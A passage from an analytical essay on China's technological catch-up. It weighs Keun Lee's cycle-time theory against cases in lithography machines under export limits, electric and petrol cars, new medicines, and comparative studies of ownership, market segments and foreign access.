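| Newest EUV ("high-NA") | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

EUV light has a wavelength about 14 times shorter than DUV light, but the standard EUV machine prints features only 3.5 times smaller than an immersion machine does because its numerical aperture is lower.

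Chipmakers can print finer patterns with an immersion machine by using multipatterning. They might print every second line first, then the others in the gaps. Low and colleagues report that this can allow immersion machines to make chips down to 7 nm. But every additional exposure takes time and has to line up with the previous ones. If each exposure has a 98% chance of being accurate enough, the chance that four all are is 92%.

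### Learning with suppliers and customers

Lithography machines fit the definition of a complex product system well. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML has about 5,100 suppliers. It sells the machines to a few expert chipmakers.

The parts also affect one another. A brighter light source prints wafers faster but heats the mirrors, which can distort the image. A more sensitive resist needs less light but may leave rougher edges. To solve such problems, ASML relies on Germany's Zeiss for optics and on chipmakers for realistic tests, because some faults appear only after a factory has printed thousands of wafers and checked the finished chips. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and helped pay for its research.

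This learning took even the industry leader a long time. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in commercial production until 2019. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) puts ASML's investment in EUV at €6 billion over 17 years.

Incumbents in lithography can lose their lead. ASML was a latecomer when it began in 1984, as Japan's Nikon and Canon were already strong competitors, but it overtook Nikon in the early 2000s. However, ASML could build on the research of its Dutch parent company Philips, buy optics from Zeiss and test its machines with the world's best chipmakers. Chinese machine makers lack most of these advantages.

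### The limits on sales to China

The United States began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales to China in 2018, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The Dutch government blocked a sale in 2019, and ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of equipment for making advanced chips. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* reports that by September 2024 the Netherlands also required export licences for immersion machines.

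These limits allowed many sales to continue. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and in June 2026 it could still buy at least one type of immersion machine. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would stop those sales too.

The restrictions do not explain why China had no competitive lithography machine of its own in 2018, because it could then buy most of the machines chipmakers were using in production. Easy access to imports may even have held Chinese machine makers back, since a chipmaker that could buy from ASML had little reason to risk its production on an unproven local machine. The restrictions have made Chinese chipmakers more willing to buy local machines, but have also deprived them of the best equipment.

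### Prototypes, working chips and volume production

A prototype lithography machine shows that the main parts can work together, and a working chip shows that the machine can print a usable pattern at least once. For profitable volume production, the machine must also be fast and reliable.

Suppose one machine prints 250 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time, while another prints 50 an hour and works 60% of the time. The first prints 5,400 wafers a day and the second 720. A factory would need seven or eight of the slower machines to replace the faster one, even if every wafer were perfect.

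| Milestone | Chinese immersion DUV | Chinese EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Reached | Reached in early 2025 |
| Working chips | A chip factory is testing the first machines | Official target 2028, but insiders consider 2030 more realistic |
| Large-scale production | Forecasts range from about two years away to the mid-2030s | Late 2030s in one detailed forecast |

The first five immersion machines from Shanghai's Aishengna are now in trials for 28 nm production, according to DIGITIMES. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) contrasts China's planned output of five machines a year with ASML's 130. It also reports that Chinese suppliers outsell the American company KLA in etching and thin-film deposition equipment. KLA mainly makes inspection equipment, so outselling it there is easy, but China has clearly advanced further in etching and deposition than in lithography.

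Huawei is helping to organize China's lithography effort by supporting Chinese suppliers and connecting them with chipmakers such as SMIC, according to *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026). This could give the suppliers practice working with customers, which ASML found so valuable.

China's lithography machines may still depend on foreign optics. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Financial Times found Zeiss lenses of a kind sold only to ASML in China's flagship DUV machine. Chinese train makers also used foreign parts at first, but they bought them openly and in large numbers, whereas a lithography company cannot plan mass production around lenses it is not supposed to have.

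The EUV prototype is in a laboratory in Shenzhen. StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*, based on a Reuters investigation from December 2025, reports that former ASML engineers built it by reverse engineering, partly with components from older ASML machines. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip, which the government wants it to do by 2028. Hiring these engineers probably brought in some tacit knowledge, but ASML's suppliers and customers hold much of the knowledge it relies on.

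TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* describes the prototype as crude and its mirrors as one of the biggest remaining problems. It also says that the project keeps each team from knowing what the others are doing, to preserve secrecy. This may protect the project from foreign governments, but it is a poor way to develop a machine whose parts affect one another so strongly.

More recent developments have not changed this much. In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that the source is three to five years from mass production. ASML's first machines for volume production had sources of about 250 watts, so exposing the same resist with 15 watts would take about 17 times as long.

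Jo (2026) interviewed two South Korean materials science professors for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. Both suspected that China's announcements of EUV progress were partly meant to attract funding or influence foreign governments. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho, said that China had announced a 193 nm machine several years earlier, but that he had yet to hear of its use in mass production.

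Huawei executive Richard Yu acknowledged the same month that China still relied on DUV machines. According to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware* (2026), Huawei is trying to compensate with a design called "logic folding", which shortens the wiring inside a chip so that signals arrive sooner. This might let older machines make better chips. But if it works well, companies with EUV machines can develop similar designs and keep their advantage.

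Forecasts for Chinese lithography machines differ widely. Analysts at the bank UBS think China is roughly where ASML was in 2004. They expect high-volume production with Chinese immersion machines in two to five years, but no viable EUV alternative within a decade. Low and colleagues expect large-scale EUV production in the late 2030s and immersion production in the mid-2030s. Their immersion forecast is for machines good enough to make 7 nm chips, which may explain part of the difference from UBS.

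ASML's experience supports an estimate of the late 2030s for commercial EUV production in China. If China also takes 13 years to get from a first machine to commercial production, it will finish in 2038. It could be faster because ASML has already shown which approach works. It could also be slower because ASML's 2006 machines were ready to ship to customers and the Shenzhen prototype was not.

### Does cumulativeness explain the exception?

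Cycle time alone gives the same prediction for telecom equipment and chips, so Lee's theory needs another factor. Cumulativeness is a sensible candidate. Park and Lee had included it in their study of South Korean and Taiwanese patents nine years before the Chinese result, so it was not invented to explain that result away.

But in that study, South Korean firms did better in technologies with high cumulativeness, which Rho and colleagues treated as an obstacle for China. Both findings could be right. A company that can afford years of losses may benefit from a cumulative technology because what it learns will stay useful, while a company with less money may run out before it sees that benefit. The outcome would then depend on cumulativeness and funding together, and a researcher would have to measure both before knowing which companies succeeded.

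Cumulativeness also does not clearly distinguish chips from telecom equipment. Chinese telecom firms depended on experience carried over between generations, as the simulation by Li, Capone and Malerba suggests, but they had a rural market in which to gain it. The most plausible explanation for China's slow progress in standard chips is therefore that cumulativeness was high and there was no easy market to start in, with cycle time adding little to the explanation.

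Lee's more recent account allows for fast change that still favours incumbents. He writes that his criterion is "less about the cycle length itself and more about entry barriers". But this explanation would be circular if the barriers to entering the chip industry were judged low because South Korea succeeded and high because China has struggled.

So far, cumulativeness explains the Chinese exception only after the fact. It could become part of the theory if researchers measured it in advance, for example by how far back chains of citations run, and used it to predict outcomes in industries they had not yet studied. Latecomers should be slow to master a short-cycle technology with long citation chains and a single world market, unless someone covers their early losses.

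Lithography machines may not be an exception to Lee's theory, since the rapid change is mostly in the chips. Chipmakers have used immersion machines for about 20 years, through many generations of chips, and EUV took 13 years to get from first shipment to commercial use. Settling the matter would require calculating the cycle time of lithography patents. Whatever the result, the machines' complexity and the need to learn with suppliers and chipmakers are good reasons to expect slow progress.

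## Electric cars and new medicines: two tests outside the original cases

Unlike chips and telecom equipment, cars allow a comparison between an old technology and a new one in the same industry. Chinese companies have made petrol cars for decades and electric cars in large numbers for only about ten years. If they have done much better with electric cars, national characteristics alone cannot explain the difference. Medicines test the theory in a field where it predicts difficulty. Lee names them as a long-cycle field, so Chinese companies should have found them hard to enter.

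### Combustion engines and batteries

Chinese carmakers long depended on foreign companies for the most difficult parts of a petrol car. In the 1980s and 1990s they mostly used imported or reverse-engineered engines, according to China Daily (2026). Japan's Mitsubishi bought 15.3% of the engine maker Dongan in 1998 and helped it produce engines and manual gearboxes. About ten years later, Mitsubishi also licensed its automatic gearbox technology to Dongan, according to Gasgoo's *Mitsubishi licenses AT tech to Dongan Auto Engine*. China was then spending more than 10 billion yuan ($1.43 billion) a year on foreign automatic gearboxes. A few foreign suppliers controlled the core technology of the newer dual-clutch gearbox, according to Gasgoo's *Over 10 Chinese automakers to jointly develop DCTs*.

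China's position in electric cars is much stronger. The market and supplier figures below come from *What Next for the Global Car Industry?* (2025), by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The export figures come from the Chinese manufacturers' association, as reported in Wang's *前10月我国汽车出口927．1万辆* (2026). They cover all vehicles, and "electric" includes plug-in hybrids, which have both a battery and a combustion engine.

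| | Combustion | Electric |
|---|---|---|
| Leading sellers in China, 2024 | Foreign companies' joint ventures | Chinese electric-only makers and Tesla, with more than half of sales |
| Leading parts suppliers | European, Japanese, Korean and North American firms, with over half of the world market for engine parts | Chinese firms, with about 80% of the world's capacity to make battery cells |
| Exports from China, January–October 2026 | 4.66 million, up 29% in a year | 4.61 million, up about 130% |

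Foreign brands' share of the Chinese market fell from 62% in 2020 to about 50% by September 2022, largely because of electric cars (Zhang 2023, *China shifts to electric overdrive as Mitsubishi takes the off ramp*). By 2024 it was little more than 40%. Chinese carmakers sold about 14 million cars at home that year, twice as many as before the pandemic. Two-thirds of these were electric, compared with less than 15% in 2019. Their sales of other cars therefore fell from about 6 million to less than 5 million, so electric cars accounted for all of their growth.

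Electric cars made up almost 55% of new cars sold in China in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026*. Yicai Global's *China’s Car Sales Fall for 13th Straight Month in October* (2026) reported that new energy vehicles, the Chinese term for electric cars and plug-in hybrids, reached a record 67.5% of retail sales in October 2026. Chinese carmakers supplied 60% of the electric cars sold worldwide in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Nearly 30% of cars sold in 2026 to be electric*.

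The comparison is imperfectly controlled because the government favoured electric cars. Buyers paid no purchase tax on them until 2026, compared with 10% on petrol cars, and their manufacturers received cheap loans. But the government had wanted a strong car industry long before it promoted electric cars, and subsidies no longer explain most of the demand. Even before incentives, nearly 70% of the battery cars sold in China in 2025 were cheaper than comparable petrol cars.

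### Which skills lost their value

A combustion engine works well only within a limited range of speeds, so it needs a gearbox with several gears. It also needs cooling and a complicated exhaust system that removes pollutants. Carmakers spent decades learning to make all of this quiet, efficient and durable. An electric motor works over a very wide range of speeds and can drive the wheels through one simple set of gears. For the same power, the electric system costs about 60% less and weighs almost two-thirds less, and an electric car has up to 80% fewer moving parts.

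In an electric car, the difficulty shifts from building the engine to storing the energy. A fuel tank costs about $200 and an average battery about $6,500. Making good batteries requires knowledge of chemistry and very consistent mass production, and engine makers had no particular advantage in either.

However, the powertrain, which stores the energy and drives the wheels, makes up only about a quarter of the price of a petrol car and a third of the price of a battery car. Electric cars still need bodies that protect people in a crash, as well as brakes, steering, suspension and seats. Parts outside the powertrain account for over two-thirds of the world market for car parts, and suppliers from rich countries are still very strong in these.

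*The Demise of the Global ICE Industry* (2025) treats the switch to battery cars as an architectural revolution, the kind of change that can displace established firms. This is reasonable for the powertrain but exaggerated for the car as a whole. Years of making unremarkable petrol cars had taught Chinese carmakers to manage suppliers and run assembly lines, and these skills remained useful when engine expertise lost much of its value. Experience carried over in this way also helped the Chinese firms in the telecom simulation.

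### Established carmakers had the same opportunity

The Nissan Leaf and BYD's first electric car both went on sale in 2010, and by 2013 nearly every large carmaker had an electric model. Many of these were "compliance" cars, made to satisfy regulators rather than to attract many customers. American, European and Japanese carmakers also had ample money for research and development, spending almost $1.2 trillion over nine years, compared with about $130 billion for Chinese carmakers. Much of the larger sum went on engines and many other parts of the car.

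Chinese carmakers also chose a different battery. Most established carmakers used nickel-based batteries, which store more energy for their weight. Chinese companies developed these too, but put cheaper lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries in small city cars. In 2019 about a quarter of their electric cars had LFP batteries, while no major established carmaker sold any. Engineers then found ways to fit LFP cells directly into the battery pack, which saved space and made the cheaper chemistry good enough for larger cars. LFP's share of BYD's batteries rose from a quarter in 2020 to over 95% in 2022. By 2024 other carmakers wanted LFP batteries too, and nearly the whole supply chain was in China.

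Electric-car batteries appear to have a short technology cycle, with one type quickly replacing another. Resale values also suggest rapid obsolescence. In late 2025, three-year-old electric cars in China kept 42% of their original value, compared with just over 50% for all cars. The IEA attributes the difference partly to rapid improvements in batteries, though buyers also worry about the condition of old ones.

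But BYD had used LFP batteries in its first electric car for consumers, and its years of experience with this older chemistry allowed it to switch so quickly. Its success therefore owes something to accumulated knowledge as well as to obsolescence. Japan's Panasonic was already an established battery maker when it became Tesla's partner in 2009, yet Japanese firms now have only about 3% of the world's capacity to make battery cells. The decline of the combustion engine can explain why Toyota's old advantages mattered less, but not why Panasonic fell behind China's CATL and BYD. China's huge market for electric cars and its early commitment to LFP explain that better.

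Electric motors are another reason to be careful. They are simpler than engines and new to most carmakers, but European and Japanese companies lead among independent suppliers of electric drives. This shows that a technological change can leave some foreign suppliers in a strong position, though not that China is weak in motors, since BYD and some other carmakers make their own.

Lindsay Whitfield, a political economist quoted in Copenhagen Business School's *Chinese EV giants challenge global car industry*, describes the shift to electric cars as a window of opportunity that reduced the value of established firms' old advantages. Her account fits the evidence well. Lee's theory also fits if batteries have a short cycle, but battery patents could also cite recent work because the field grew rapidly or because China itself succeeded. China's share of the world's electric propulsion patents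 rose from 2.4% in 2010 to 26.9% in 2020, according to ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in the Electric Vehicle and Battery Industries?* (2024). Complexity also predicts the outcome, since an electric powertrain has fewer parts than a conventional one and factories can make millions of nearly identical battery cells. Cars are therefore much better evidence against purely national explanations than for any one theory about technology.

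### China's petrol car exports

China's exports of petrol and diesel vehicles are harder to explain. They made up half of its vehicle exports in the first ten months of 2026 and were still growing. Auto123 cites a consultancy's estimate that 76% of the vehicles China has exported since 2020 had petrol engines. These sales would be surprising if combustion engines were as difficult for latecomers as jet engines.

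Surplus capacity is part of the explanation. As Chinese buyers switched to electric cars, petrol-car factories lost customers at home and sold their output cheaply in eastern Europe, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. These exports are clearer evidence of market catch-up than of technological catch-up. Also, not all of China's car exports come from Chinese companies. Associated Press' *China’s passenger car exports surge in October as domestic demand remains weak* (2026) includes a photograph of new Teslas waiting for shipment in Shanghai.

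Still, millions of foreign customers would not buy Chinese cars if the engines were very bad. Great Wall Motors set up its own engine division in 2000 and by 2015 had a full range of engines, some of which it supplied to other brands. About a third of the electric cars sold in China in 2025 were plug-in hybrids, so companies famous for batteries also need competent engines. China probably did catch up a good deal in combustion technology, but more slowly. Combustion engines have improved only gradually in recent decades, which makes it easier to catch up. It may become easier still if the leading carmakers invest less in new engines.

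The IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that carmakers focused on combustion have about 98% of combustion sales but only about 55% of electric sales. Many of these carmakers are Chinese, so the 98% is not the foreign share of combustion sales. Export figures also overstate final sales, because more than a million electric cars that China exported over 18 months had not yet been registered as sold abroad. Shipping times explain some of this, but dealers in some countries may have more cars than they can easily sell.

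### Lee's two judgments about cars

Lee, Cho and Jin (*Dynamics of catch-up in mobile phones and automobiles in China*, 2009) judged that Chinese carmakers had caught up quickly after entering the industry. In later work, Lee describes car technology as relying more on tacit knowledge and having longer cycles than electronics, which should make catching up slow. The two judgments are compatible because they concern different achievements.

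In their 2009 paper, Lee and colleagues compared industries by their knowledge, markets and institutions. They attributed the carmakers' quick start to two things: companies could buy much of the technology in the form of equipment and parts, and many components were becoming more modular. But they considered the carmakers' long-term future uncertain because the industry also required a great deal of tacit knowledge and skill in integration. They expected mobile phones to have better long-term prospects, though they thought frequent innovation might be an obstacle. That concern is nearly the opposite of the usual argument for short cycles.

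The later judgment comes from a comparison of patents at South Korea's Hyundai and Japan's Mitsubishi. Hyundai licensed Mitsubishi's technology from 1973 and depended on it for engines and gearboxes, then developed its own in the 1990s. It passed Mitsubishi in number of patents in 1998 and in sales in 2001, but did not match it in patent quality, measured by how often later patents cited each company's patents, until 2005. Samsung had passed Sony in patent quality 12 years before it did so in sales. Lee attributed Hyundai's slower progress to car technology, which relies more on tacit knowledge and has a longer cycle. The comparison included no Chinese carmakers and, like that of Huawei and Ericsson, did not compare cycle times between industries.

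Hyundai also shows that a latecomer could master the combustion car in about 25 years. China had a similar source of expertise in Mitsubishi, which invested in Dongan, but its carmakers gained their lead through electric cars. Lee and colleagues concluded in 2017 that latecomers would not ultimately succeed by following the leaders' path and often needed to leapfrog. Electric cars support this conclusion better for China than for the industry in general, because Hyundai did well with combustion cars.

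China's new lead is also smaller in revenue than in the number of electric cars. In 2023 eight of the world's ten largest carmakers by revenue were still based in North America, western Europe or Japan, according to Whitfield and Wuttke (2024).

### Medicines as a long-cycle test

A new medicine usually begins with a target, such as a protein that helps a tumour grow. Researchers look for a substance that acts on the target, test it in cells and animals, then give it to increasing numbers of people in clinical trials. Most candidates fail. A drug's mechanism is the way it acts on the body. A company can try a new mechanism or make a better drug that uses a known one.

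Lee treats South Korean firms' move into long-cycle fields such as biomedicals as a sign that they have matured. China's drug industry should therefore have struggled at first and improved only after the country succeeded in electronics. This is broadly what happened. When Huawei was already winning contracts in Europe, Chinese drug companies were known mainly for generic medicines and ingredients. They have since developed several drugs that foreign doctors and companies want.

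Zanubrutinib, a blood cancer drug from the company BeiGene, won American approval in November 2019. It blocks the same protein as the older American drug ibrutinib, but more selectively. In a trial directly comparing the two, leukaemia took longer to get worse in patients taking zanubrutinib. This is technological catch-up, although the mechanism was already known.

Ivonescimab, from the Chinese company Akeso, is more original. It blocks two proteins at once, one that tumours use to escape the immune system and another that helps them grow blood vessels. In a Chinese lung cancer trial reported in 2024, patients on ivonescimab typically went about 11 months before their disease worsened, compared with about 6 months for those on Keytruda, one of the world's best-selling drugs. Other companies had already developed successful drugs against each protein, so Akeso's achievement was to block both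 with a single molecule.

Dorzagliatin, a diabetes drug that China approved in 2022, was the first approved drug anywhere to work by activating glucokinase, an enzyme that helps the body sense blood sugar. However, its Chinese developer had licensed the compound from the Swiss company Roche, so a new mechanism in a Chinese drug is not always a Chinese discovery.

Foreign companies' willingness to pay for Chinese drugs is useful evidence because they have little political reason to flatter Chinese science. In 2025 the American company Pfizer agreed to pay $1.25 billion upfront for rights to a drug from China's 3SBio that blocks the same two proteins as ivonescimab. The upfront sum is more informative than the much larger totals that companies often announce, because most of the money in those totals is due only if the drug later succeeds. A licensed drug looks promising but may still fail.

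These drugs are well-known successes, so they cannot show how often Chinese projects succeed. Counting candidates or clinical trials would give a broader picture but could exaggerate China's position, because twenty companies working on the same known target would add twenty candidates but perhaps no new mechanism.

### Three readings of China's new drugs

Medicines would refute Lee's theory if Chinese firms had mastered them as quickly as short-cycle fields, without help from earlier success elsewhere. The industry's late start makes that hard to argue. The late start does not confirm the detour either, because almost any industry that improved after 2015 did so after China had succeeded in electronics.

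The detour explains the improvement only if experience in short-cycle fields helped. South Korea's Samsung is a clear example, since it used its wealth and manufacturing experience from electronics to set up a company that makes biological medicines. The link is weaker for BeiGene, founded in 2010 by an American entrepreneur and a Chinese-born biochemist. Electronics may still have helped indirectly by making China richer and paying for universities, but other industries, such as construction and toys, also did this.

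The third reading is that medicines had lower barriers than their long cycle implies. Journals publish research on new targets, and a patent on a conventional drug shows the molecule's exact structure, which helps chemists elsewhere design a different molecule for the same target. Patents also last only about 20 years, so much of the old knowledge in a long-cycle field is free to use. Contract research companies such as WuXi AppTec, founded in Shanghai in 2000, do laboratory work for other firms, so a start-up can hire skills and equipment much as Chinese solar companies bought production lines. It can also sell foreign rights to a larger partner, which then handles the most expensive trials and overseas marketing.

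This reading fits zanubrutinib and ivonescimab best, since both began with known targets. It has limits, because biological drugs such as ivonescimab are made in living cells and depend on manufacturing skills that a patent does not fully convey. Foreign approval can also be a serious barrier. In 2022 American regulators refused to approve sintilimab, a Chinese lung cancer drug, largely because its main trial took place only in China.

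Better evidence could help distinguish between the three readings. Researchers could calculate the cycle time of each class of medicines from patents filed before about 2010, when Chinese companies were still minor, and adjust it for growth. If Chinese companies later did best in the classes with the shortest cycles, medicines would support Lee's theory. If they did equally well in classes with long cycles, the theory would need another explanation for their success, and researchers could trace the founders' careers and funding to see whether electronics provided it.

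Researchers could test the third reading by comparing classes that have similar cycle times but differ in the amount of published research and in access to contract laboratories. Chinese firms should do better where both are plentiful. They should also be much slower to produce drugs with new mechanisms, because published work on a target helps less when nobody yet knows whether acting on it will treat the disease. A steady supply of such drugs, discovered in China and successful in international trials, would show that Chinese firms had moved beyond the opportunities opened by other people's research.

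## What the cases share and the rival explanations

The car and medicine cases each fit several explanations, as do most of the earlier ones. Comparing all the cases helps show which features separate China's successes from its disappointments, and whether markets, ownership or money explain the difference better than technology does.

### The cases side by side

Cycle times in the table are relative to the average for all patents, which is set at 1.0. A round of learning runs from designing a product to correcting the faults that appear in use. A dagger (†) marks a judgement rather than a measurement, and a dagger on a column heading applies to the whole column.

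| Case | Cycle time | Cumulativeness† | Complexity† | Round of learning† | Low-end market† | Equipment or designs for sale | Foreign limits on supply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom equipment | 0.68–0.77 | Medium | High | About 2 years | Yes, rural | Parts | Few at first | Leads since the 2010s |
| Solar panels | Shorter than wind | Medium | Low | Weeks | No, subsidized exports | Whole production lines | Few | Leads in output since about 2007, in technology since about 2020 |
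| High-speed trains | Unknown | Medium | High | About 4 years | No, one state buyer | Designs, with training | Few | Own standard train in service since 2017 |
| Electric cars | Probably short† | Medium | Medium | 2–4 years | Yes, city cars | Partly | Few | 60% of world sales in 2025 |
| Wind turbines | Longer than solar | High | High | Several years | Yes, protected | Licensed designs | Few | Strong at home, weak abroad in 2020 |
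| Petrol cars | Probably long† | High | Medium | About 5 years | Yes, small cars | Engines and gearboxes | Few | Slow progress, large exports by 2026 |
| New medicines | Long | Medium | Low | About 10 years | Yes, generics | Laboratory services | Few | Several sought-after drugs since 2019 |
| Advanced chips | 0.70–0.78 | High | Medium | 3–4 years | Logic yes, memory no | Yes, until the limits | Tight since 2022 | About eight years behind in 2026 |
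| Lithography machines | Unknown | High | High | Up to 13 years | Little | Machines, not designs | EUV blocked since 2019 | First five immersion machines in 2026 |
| Airliner engines | Probably long† | High | High | 10–15 years | No | Engines, not current designs | Some, mainly military | None certified by December 2026 |

The first four cases are clear successes, and the last three clearly lag. The other three are mixed.

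Only telecom equipment and chips have figures for relative cycle time, and the two figures are almost the same. Lee's measure also puts medicines among the long-cycle fields. For the other cases, explaining China's record by cycle length is partly guesswork.

In all seven clear cases, China lags where there are foreign limits on supply and has caught up where there are none. But governments have little reason to deny China something it can already make, so the limits are partly a result of the lag. In lithography, the limits also came too late to have caused the lag.

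The length of a round of learning fits the cases better than the other features do. China succeeded where a round took up to about four years and lagged where it took ten or more. Chips are the exception among the clear cases. Medicines also fit poorly, since China has done fairly well despite years of clinical trials. Complexity fits less well than cycle length because China succeeded in telecom networks and high-speed trains, which are both complex. A low-end market helps to explain China's success in telecom equipment, but not in solar panels or trains.

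Long cycles may seem to matter more than they do because people usually measure technological gaps in years. China is about eight years behind in chips, which is at least two generations, and about ten years behind in airliner engines, which is at most one. Measured in generations, China is further behind in chips.

The four successes also had customers who bought large quantities of early, inferior products: small towns, subsidized European solar buyers, the railway ministry and drivers of cheap city cars. But Chinese makers of ordinary logic chips had such customers too and have not reached the frontier.

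### Does the pace of improvement do better?

Cycle time is meant to show how fast a technology changes, which researchers can also measure directly. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, studied 28 technologies whose cited patents had average ages of 6.7 to 18.3 years. Technologies that cited younger patents tended to improve faster (the correlation between citation age and improvement rate was −0.59). Citation age therefore reflects the pace of change, but it accounts for only about a third of the variation among technologies (0.59² ≈ 0.35).

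Triulzi and Magee (2020) give the improvement rates in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*. They assume that performance grows exponentially at a rate *k*, so the yearly improvement is *e*^*k* − 1. For wireless communication, *k* is 0.504, or about 66% a year. The yearly improvement is 44% for computer processors, 27% for lithography, 10% for solar power, 7% for batteries and 6% for combustion engines.

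These rates also do not separate the technologies in which China leads from those in which it lags. China leads in wireless equipment, which improved very quickly, but also in solar panels and batteries, which improved slowly. It lags in chips and lithography, which improved faster than solar panels or batteries. The comparison is rough because each technology is measured in its own units, such as watts per dollar for solar, and the lithography data end in 1986. Still, it gives little support to the idea that latecomers do best wherever technology changes fastest.

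### What three comparative studies found

Lee and colleagues (2017) studied the technology, firms, market and government policy of four Chinese industries. They concluded that successful catch-up required Chinese-owned firms to grow, and that foreign investment alone was not enough. Markets with several segments helped these firms, and the most useful kind of government help differed between industries. These conclusions seem sensible, but with at least four influences and only four industries, the study cannot show how much each influence mattered.

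Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Catch-up in Complex Products and Systems*, compared individual companies instead. They drew on a European ranking of the world's largest spenders on research and development for 2017–2020 and on data on Chinese listed companies. They used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis to find combinations of conditions that usually accompany success. Each company gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits each condition, and its score for a combination is its lowest score on any condition in it.

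If *x* is a company's score for the combination and *y* its score for success,

consistency = Σ min(*x*, *y*) / Σ *x*

Suppose three companies score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 for a combination and 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2 for success. The consistency is (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 1.7, or about 0.88. Researchers often treat a consistency of 0.8 or more as evidence that the combination is enough for success.

Xu and colleagues found several such combinations of strategy and outside conditions for state-owned companies. Other companies had more trouble adapting to changes around them and using their resources well. The method suits the subject because it allows for more than one route to success. But companies that failed early rarely become large research spenders, so they are missing from the comparison. Orders from state buyers may also explain why state-owned companies performed better.

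Liu, Guo and Rogers (2025), in *Catch-up of CoPs in GIS and IVC*, examined one Chinese industry, advanced computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal parts by following a program. They followed it through several periods of globalization and three stages: research, turning the results into something a factory could make, and selling it. They found that progress depended most on connecting domestic and foreign resources, including pilot plants where engineers could try out new machines, across all three stages. They also considered government guidance essential.

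Their explanation is plausible for a product whose faults often appear only in a working factory. But Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* reports that China still depends heavily on foreign companies for the best machine tools. Their explanation therefore covers only what helped the industry advance part of the way to the frontier. China's lag in machine tools fits Lee's theory, since they are a long-cycle field.

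### Market segments and competition

*Constructing a Ladder for Growth* (Brandt and Thun, 2016) compares the segments of a market to the rungs of a ladder. Local firms can start with cheap products, where they face little foreign competition. More expensive segments give foreign companies a reason to make products and parts locally, which develops suppliers and trains workers that local firms can use later. A government may accidentally remove a rung, for example by limiting which firms can enter the industry or by restricting foreign investment.

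Brandt (2022), in *Industrial Upgrading in China*, illustrated this by comparing cars with heavy construction equipment. Both were mature industries in which Japan and South Korea had succeeded, and both had a similar range of product quality. China had a huge low-end market for both, but its firms did much better in construction equipment. By 2014 the four largest makers of wheel loaders, three of them Chinese, had nearly 70% of the Chinese market. A brokerage tested 13 brands of excavator in 2013 and found no technology gap between the best Chinese and foreign ones.

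Chinese carmakers had trouble moving up from the smallest class of car. In 2012, Chinese brands had four of the five best-selling models in that class, one of the five in the next class, and none in the two above that. Brandt attributes the difference between the industries to government policies going back to the 1980s.

This comparison is more informative than most because the two industries had so much in common. Nobody seems to have checked whether their cycle times were also similar. If they were, cycle time could not explain the different outcomes. But excavator buyers may judge a machine mainly by its cost per hour of work, while car buyers also care about noise, comfort and brand. The excavator test ran for only 185 working hours, too few to show how long the machines last.

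Segmented markets also explain the order of Huawei's successes, which cycle time does not. They explain China's success in solar panels less well, because Chinese companies sold almost all their panels abroad at first. Cycle time gives at least some reason to expect that success, as solar had a shorter cycle than wind.

Market segments matter partly because they give new firms somewhere to start. In Brandt's figures for 1998–2007, new firms account for about 70% of the productivity growth in special-purpose machinery and in transport equipment. In oil processing, where state-owned firms still had 75% of the industry in 2007, productivity fell sharply. Open competition may explain the difference, although rising oil prices could also have affected the result.

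### State-owned, private and hybrid firms

In *Growth, Upgrading and Limited Catch-up in China's Semiconductor Industry*, Fuller (2019) argues that who owns and finances a firm matters more than how much the government supports it. He compared Chinese domestic firms, the Chinese operations of foreign companies, and "hybrids", which are based in China but have offshore owners and financing. Only the hybrids made substantial technological progress. State-owned firms received most of the money, technology and orders the government directed to the industry but generally failed to become innovative.

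Ownership can explain differences between chip firms that cycle time cannot, because the firms all worked in the same industry. Ownership may matter because private investors abroad stop funding a firm that keeps failing, whereas officials may rescue it to protect jobs or their own careers.

Fuller's result seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that state-owned companies did better. Both could be right if the advantages of state ownership depend on the customer. A state-owned train maker sells to a state railway that can wait for it to improve, but a chip company has to match products its customers can buy elsewhere.

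Electric cars are harder to explain by ownership. BYD was private both when it sold small petrol cars and when it became a leader in electric ones, so ownership cannot explain why it did so much better with electric cars. Cycle time might explain the difference, if batteries have a shorter technology cycle than combustion engines.

### Access to foreign technology

Foreign restrictions explain China's recent difficulties with advanced chips better than cycle time does. Lee's original theory predicts success in chips, but Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the EUV machines that the leading chipmakers use. Lee now gives these restrictions some weight, arguing in *Between Two Economic Traps* (2024) that American restrictions on technology could keep China from becoming the economic equal of the United States.

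The limits may hurt more as China advances. Rhodium Group found that industrial upgrading has sometimes increased China's demand for highly specialized imports. A factory making simple chips can choose among many suppliers, but one making the best chips may depend on a single foreign company for a machine or chemical.

Chinese carmakers remained behind in petrol cars even though foreign companies sold China engines, gearboxes and licences for decades. If combustion engines are a long-cycle technology, as Lee believes, his theory explains this lag better than foreign restrictions on access to technology do.

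Limits on foreign equipment are also hard to test as an explanation because they hurt chipmakers but help local equipment makers, so they could explain either failure or success. A clearer prediction is that chipmakers suffer first, and local suppliers later improve faster in the restricted types of equipment than in the others. If suppliers improved equally in both, the limits probably did not cause the improvement.

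### Weak original research

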